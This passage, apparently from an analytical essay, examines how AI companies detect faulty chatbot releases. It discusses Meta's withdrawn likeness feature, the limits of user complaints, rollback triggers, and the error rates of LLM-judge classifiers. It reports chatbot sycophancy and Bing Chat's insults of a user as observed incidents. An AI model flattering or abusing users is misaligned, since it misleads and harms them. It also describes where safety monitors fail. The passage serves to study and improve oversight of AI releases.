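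The same bias makes public complaint look more important than it is, because the public seldom hears about faults that companies find themselves, while journalists report on features that companies withdraw after an outcry. Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, mentions an AI feature in Google Earth that lasted one day. Faults that nobody has noticed are also missing from the reported cases, so the true record could be worse.

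### Meta's Instagram feature

On 7 July 2026, Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator in its Meta AI chatbot. Users could tag any adult's public Instagram account to generate a picture that included that person. Meta didn't notify people when somebody used their likeness, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). The feature was on by default for public accounts, so anyone who objected had to turn it off (Identity Theft Resource Center, *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*, 2026).

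The advocacy group Public Citizen called this an "egregious invasion" of privacy, and the talent agency CAA demanded that Meta ask for consent first. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey report in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* that the actor Hannah Einbinder urged people to turn the feature off, and that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA did the same on Thursday 9 July. On Friday Meta withdrew the feature, which it said had "missed the mark", and kept the rest of Muse Image. The withdrawal came 76 hours and 40 minutes after the announcement, according to the times given in Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026).

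Public complaint worked quickly here partly because the fault was in the rule itself, so critics could spot it by reading how the feature worked, without waiting for somebody to make a harmful picture. Meta could also remove the feature without changing the model.

Meta could have found the problem before launch in the same way. It told Axios that the tool had protections against violent, sexual and defamatory images of real people, but those don't address whether the people pictured agreed to appear. A reviewer who asked about consent would have found the answer in the design, and Grok's editing of strangers' photos had already gone badly six months earlier.

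A canary release would have been less useful because it would have measured the responses of the users making the pictures, who were presumably satisfied. The people in the pictures might not have known the pictures existed. The withdrawal also could not recall any pictures that users had already downloaded.

### What it costs to rely on complaint

A company that waits for complaints lets the harm happen first, and a simple formula gives a rough idea of how much:

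people harmed before the company acts = complaints it needs ÷ share of harmed people who complain

If a company acts after 50 complaints and 1 in 100 of the people harmed complains, the fault will have harmed 5,000 people by then, or 500,000 if only 1 in 10,000 complains. A smaller release gives the company more time and limits further harm while engineers reverse the fault, but it doesn't change these totals.

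The share of affected users who complain depends on the kind of harm. It is probably high for insults like Bing Chat's, and much lower for flattery that people enjoy or a leak they never discover.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, the image-sharing site, takes a random sample of what users saw each day and has a language model label the content that breaks its rules. Across policies, the resulting rates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports. People under-report many harms, and some don't report content they were looking for. Rare violations also produce too few reports to analyse. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much harm the reports missed. Complaints about chatbots are probably an even poorer guide to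 harm, because a conversation usually has only one reader.

Complaints are also noisy, which slowed Anthropic's response in both 2025 and 2026. In 2026, it began investigating in early March but didn't reverse the first of the three changes until 7 April.

Companies respond faster to organised or famous people. Meta withdrew its feature the day after SAG-AFTRA's appeal, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of a campaign whose posts, in Lai's sample, came from 381 accounts. The tester in India who reported Bing Chat's abuse on a support forum waited 86 days for Microsoft to limit conversations. The union had a good case, but its influence came from the size of its audience, which is a poor measure of how many people a fault harms or how badly.

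Fixing a fault doesn't fully restore trust. In *Anthropic*, a blog post about the 2025 faults, Willison welcomed the company's detailed explanation but thought its reputation for serving models reliably had "taken a notable hit". In 2026, some customers cancelled their subscriptions before Anthropic confirmed they were right. A company that tells customers nothing is wrong, and then has to admit otherwise, will find it harder to reassure them next time.

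### What complaint does well

Users can run into and report faults that nobody thought to test for. Their reports helped lead to repairs at Tesla, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic said it was able to find and fix the 2026 faults because customers had used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online.

Complaints are also easy to collect, and a company can make them much more informative by recording which version each person was using. If 2 in every 1,000 users of the old version complain in a day, and 3 in every 1,000 users of the new one, the company would need about 39,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the groups removes some of the noise, because a news story about chatbots getting worse should affect both. The comparison would work best for faults like those in Claude Code, which users disliked but Anthropic's tests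 missed.

### Triggers for a chatbot

A company could combine complaints with faster signals. The right response depends on how soon a signal appears, how reliable it is and how much harm a false alarm would do.

| Time to appear | What to measure | Response | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Errors, slow or empty replies, garbled text | Software reverses the release | A short delay to a good release |
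| Hours | Share of sampled conversations that a classifier marks as breaking policy | Software pauses the release and calls a person | Hours of delay, and staff time spent reading conversations |
| Days | Sycophancy scores, complaints per 1,000 users | Software stops the release from growing, and a person decides whether to reverse it | Days of delay, or the loss of a model that was only warmer |
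| Weeks | Signs of dependence | A person investigates | Weeks of study, or the loss of a model that people rely on |

Software can reverse a release within minutes on these signals because they are easy to count and a mistaken reversal does little harm. It should compare the new version with a control group, since some users want replies in Thai and those replies are not faults. An urgent safety repair needs an exception, because reversing it would bring back the danger. The software should instead pause the release of the repair and call someone.

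False alarms become more likely as the company adds triggers. With 12 independent triggers that each have a 1% chance of a false alarm per release, about 11% of good releases would set off at least one (1 − 0.99¹² = 0.11). A company that released twice a week would reverse about 12 good releases a year. That is tolerable if engineers can retry the release the same day.

**Hours.** Pinterest's system shows that a company can check large samples quickly. It labels more than a million items a day, at about a twentieth of the cost of human review. But rare violations make even small error rates important. If *f* is the share of harmless items that the model wrongly flags, and *r* is the share of real violations that it catches, then:

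measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Suppose 0.1% of a chatbot's conversations break the rules, and a classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The measured rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.19%, and more than half of the flagged conversations are harmless.

A control group helps because false alarms should be equally common in both groups. With a perfect classifier, a company would need about 78,000 conversations from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.10% to 0.15%. With this classifier it would need about 164,000 from each, which a large service could easily sample.

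A larger sample doesn't help if the classifier makes more mistakes on one version than on the other. If the new version's style raised the share of false flags from 0.1% to 0.15%, the measured rate would rise from 0.19% to 0.24%, about as much as if real violations had risen by half. This is a realistic worry because *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges checked on one model's replies became less reliable on another's.

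The usual remedy is to have people check some of the labels. When Pinterest's weekly figures move by more than a set amount, the system alerts the person on duty. Staff rerun the labelling on the same sample and have experts examine the items that affected the result most before accepting the change as real. A chatbot company could do the same with conversations from both versions, without telling reviewers which was which, but it would need users' permission or strict privacy controls. If nobody responded to an alert within an hour or two, software should reverse the release, because a missed alert at night would otherwise leave the canary's users exposed until morning.

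Waiting for a person to decide makes less sense when the new version does something the old one almost never did, such as making sexualised images of children. A second classifier could check each flag, and a few confirmed cases should be enough for software to switch off the feature. If it were a false alarm, users would lose image editing for a few hours.

The classifier also has to apply the company's own rules. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models different definitions of what counts as unsafe. The models could learn new slang from an explanation, but when a definition conflicted with their existing standard of safety, they tended to apply the existing standard. A company with unusual rules, such as one whose chatbot serves crime reporters, could therefore get an alarm that doesn't reflect its own policy.

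*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proposes a partial fix that uses a classifier's internal state to predict when its verdict will conflict with the company's policy. The method made all three tested classifiers follow the policy more closely, although only on single exchanges in English. It also requires access to the classifier's internals, which a company renting a closed model wouldn't have.

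Measurements of model judges' accuracy vary a good deal. Across 80 examples in *Chain of Risk* (2026), two model judges agreed with people at least as often as people agreed with one another. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges often contradicted one another, and that the problem varied by language. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), an older Claude model judged the replies of agents with memory in 855 cases. It raised 112 false alarms and missed only 2 unsafe replies. A judge like that is useful for deciding which replies a person should read, but software that acted on its verdicts alone would roll back many good releases.

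A large service could collect enough replies within minutes to score them for flattery, but people would need days to work out what the scores meant. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers one way to score a chatbot, rating it on uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Three language models using the scale could tell chatbots instructed to be sycophantic from those instructed not to be, but the change in a real update would probably be subtler.

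*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that a model's ratings agreed with people's at least as well as people's agreed with one another. The results in *FIGS* (2026) were less encouraging. One model judge matched people's scores on a four-point scale 78% of the time on the examples used to validate it, but only 59% of the time on a separate set. One person labelled the separate set, so some of the disagreement may be due to that person's labelling.

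In *PersistBench* (2026), a judge sorted 50 replies into acceptable and sycophantic, and was right 78% of the time. The published scores imply that it caught 25 of 31 sycophantic replies and wrongly flagged 5 of 19 acceptable ones. At those error rates, detecting a rise in sycophantic replies from 5% to 7% would take about 28,000 replies from each version, compared with 2,200 for a perfect judge. The judge might do better on ordinary conversations than on a test built to provoke failures. But 28,000 replies would be a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's output, so OpenAI could have used a mediocre judge in April 2025, provided its error rates were the same for both versions.

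That condition may not hold. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) compared two models' scores for romantic advice with people's scores. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with people less closely about its own replies than about GPT-5 Mini's, while GPT-5 Mini agreed with them more closely about its own. *Sweet Talkers* interprets the second result as favouritism, though closer agreement with people is odd evidence of favouritism. A judge's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the reply, which is a good reason to use more than one judge.

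Disagreement between judges can also help identify sycophantic replies. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), two models judging AI tutors disagreed in 530 cases, and human reviewers decided that 520 of those were sycophantic. A company could therefore have people review the replies its judges disagree on first. It should also check some replies that both judges passed, because the reviewers overturned 10 verdicts in a random sample of 100 cases where the judges had agreed.

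The person who decides also has to distinguish flattery from kindness. On the Social Sycophancy Scale, ratings of sycophancy were linked to ratings of empathy, so a trigger based on the score alone could reject a model for being considerate. That would be a serious mistake, given how OpenAI's users reacted to losing GPT-4o's warmth.

Dependence, which develops over weeks, is the hardest harm to turn into a trigger for automatic rollback. Usage figures don't distinguish dependence from usefulness, so the company would have to look for something more specific, such as users saying they have stopped talking to their friends. Someone would also have to check whether those users were already isolated.

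To measure a slow effect, the company has to keep some people on the old version for weeks, but it doesn't need many. Suppose a service with 500 million users could accurately count signs of emotional attachment, and they occurred at OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15% of weekly users. With about 1.1 million people in each group, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise. The group kept on the old version would be just over 0.2% of users, much less than the 5% that LinkedIn sometimes holds back, though the company would have to keep the old model running for them.

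Software shouldn't roll back a release automatically on this signal, because by then some people will rely on the new version, as others did on GPT-4o. A person could instead limit very long conversations, change how the model responds to lonely users, or withdraw the model with notice. As with any staged release, that person has to weigh delay against harm, but here delay leaves people on the version that may be harming them.
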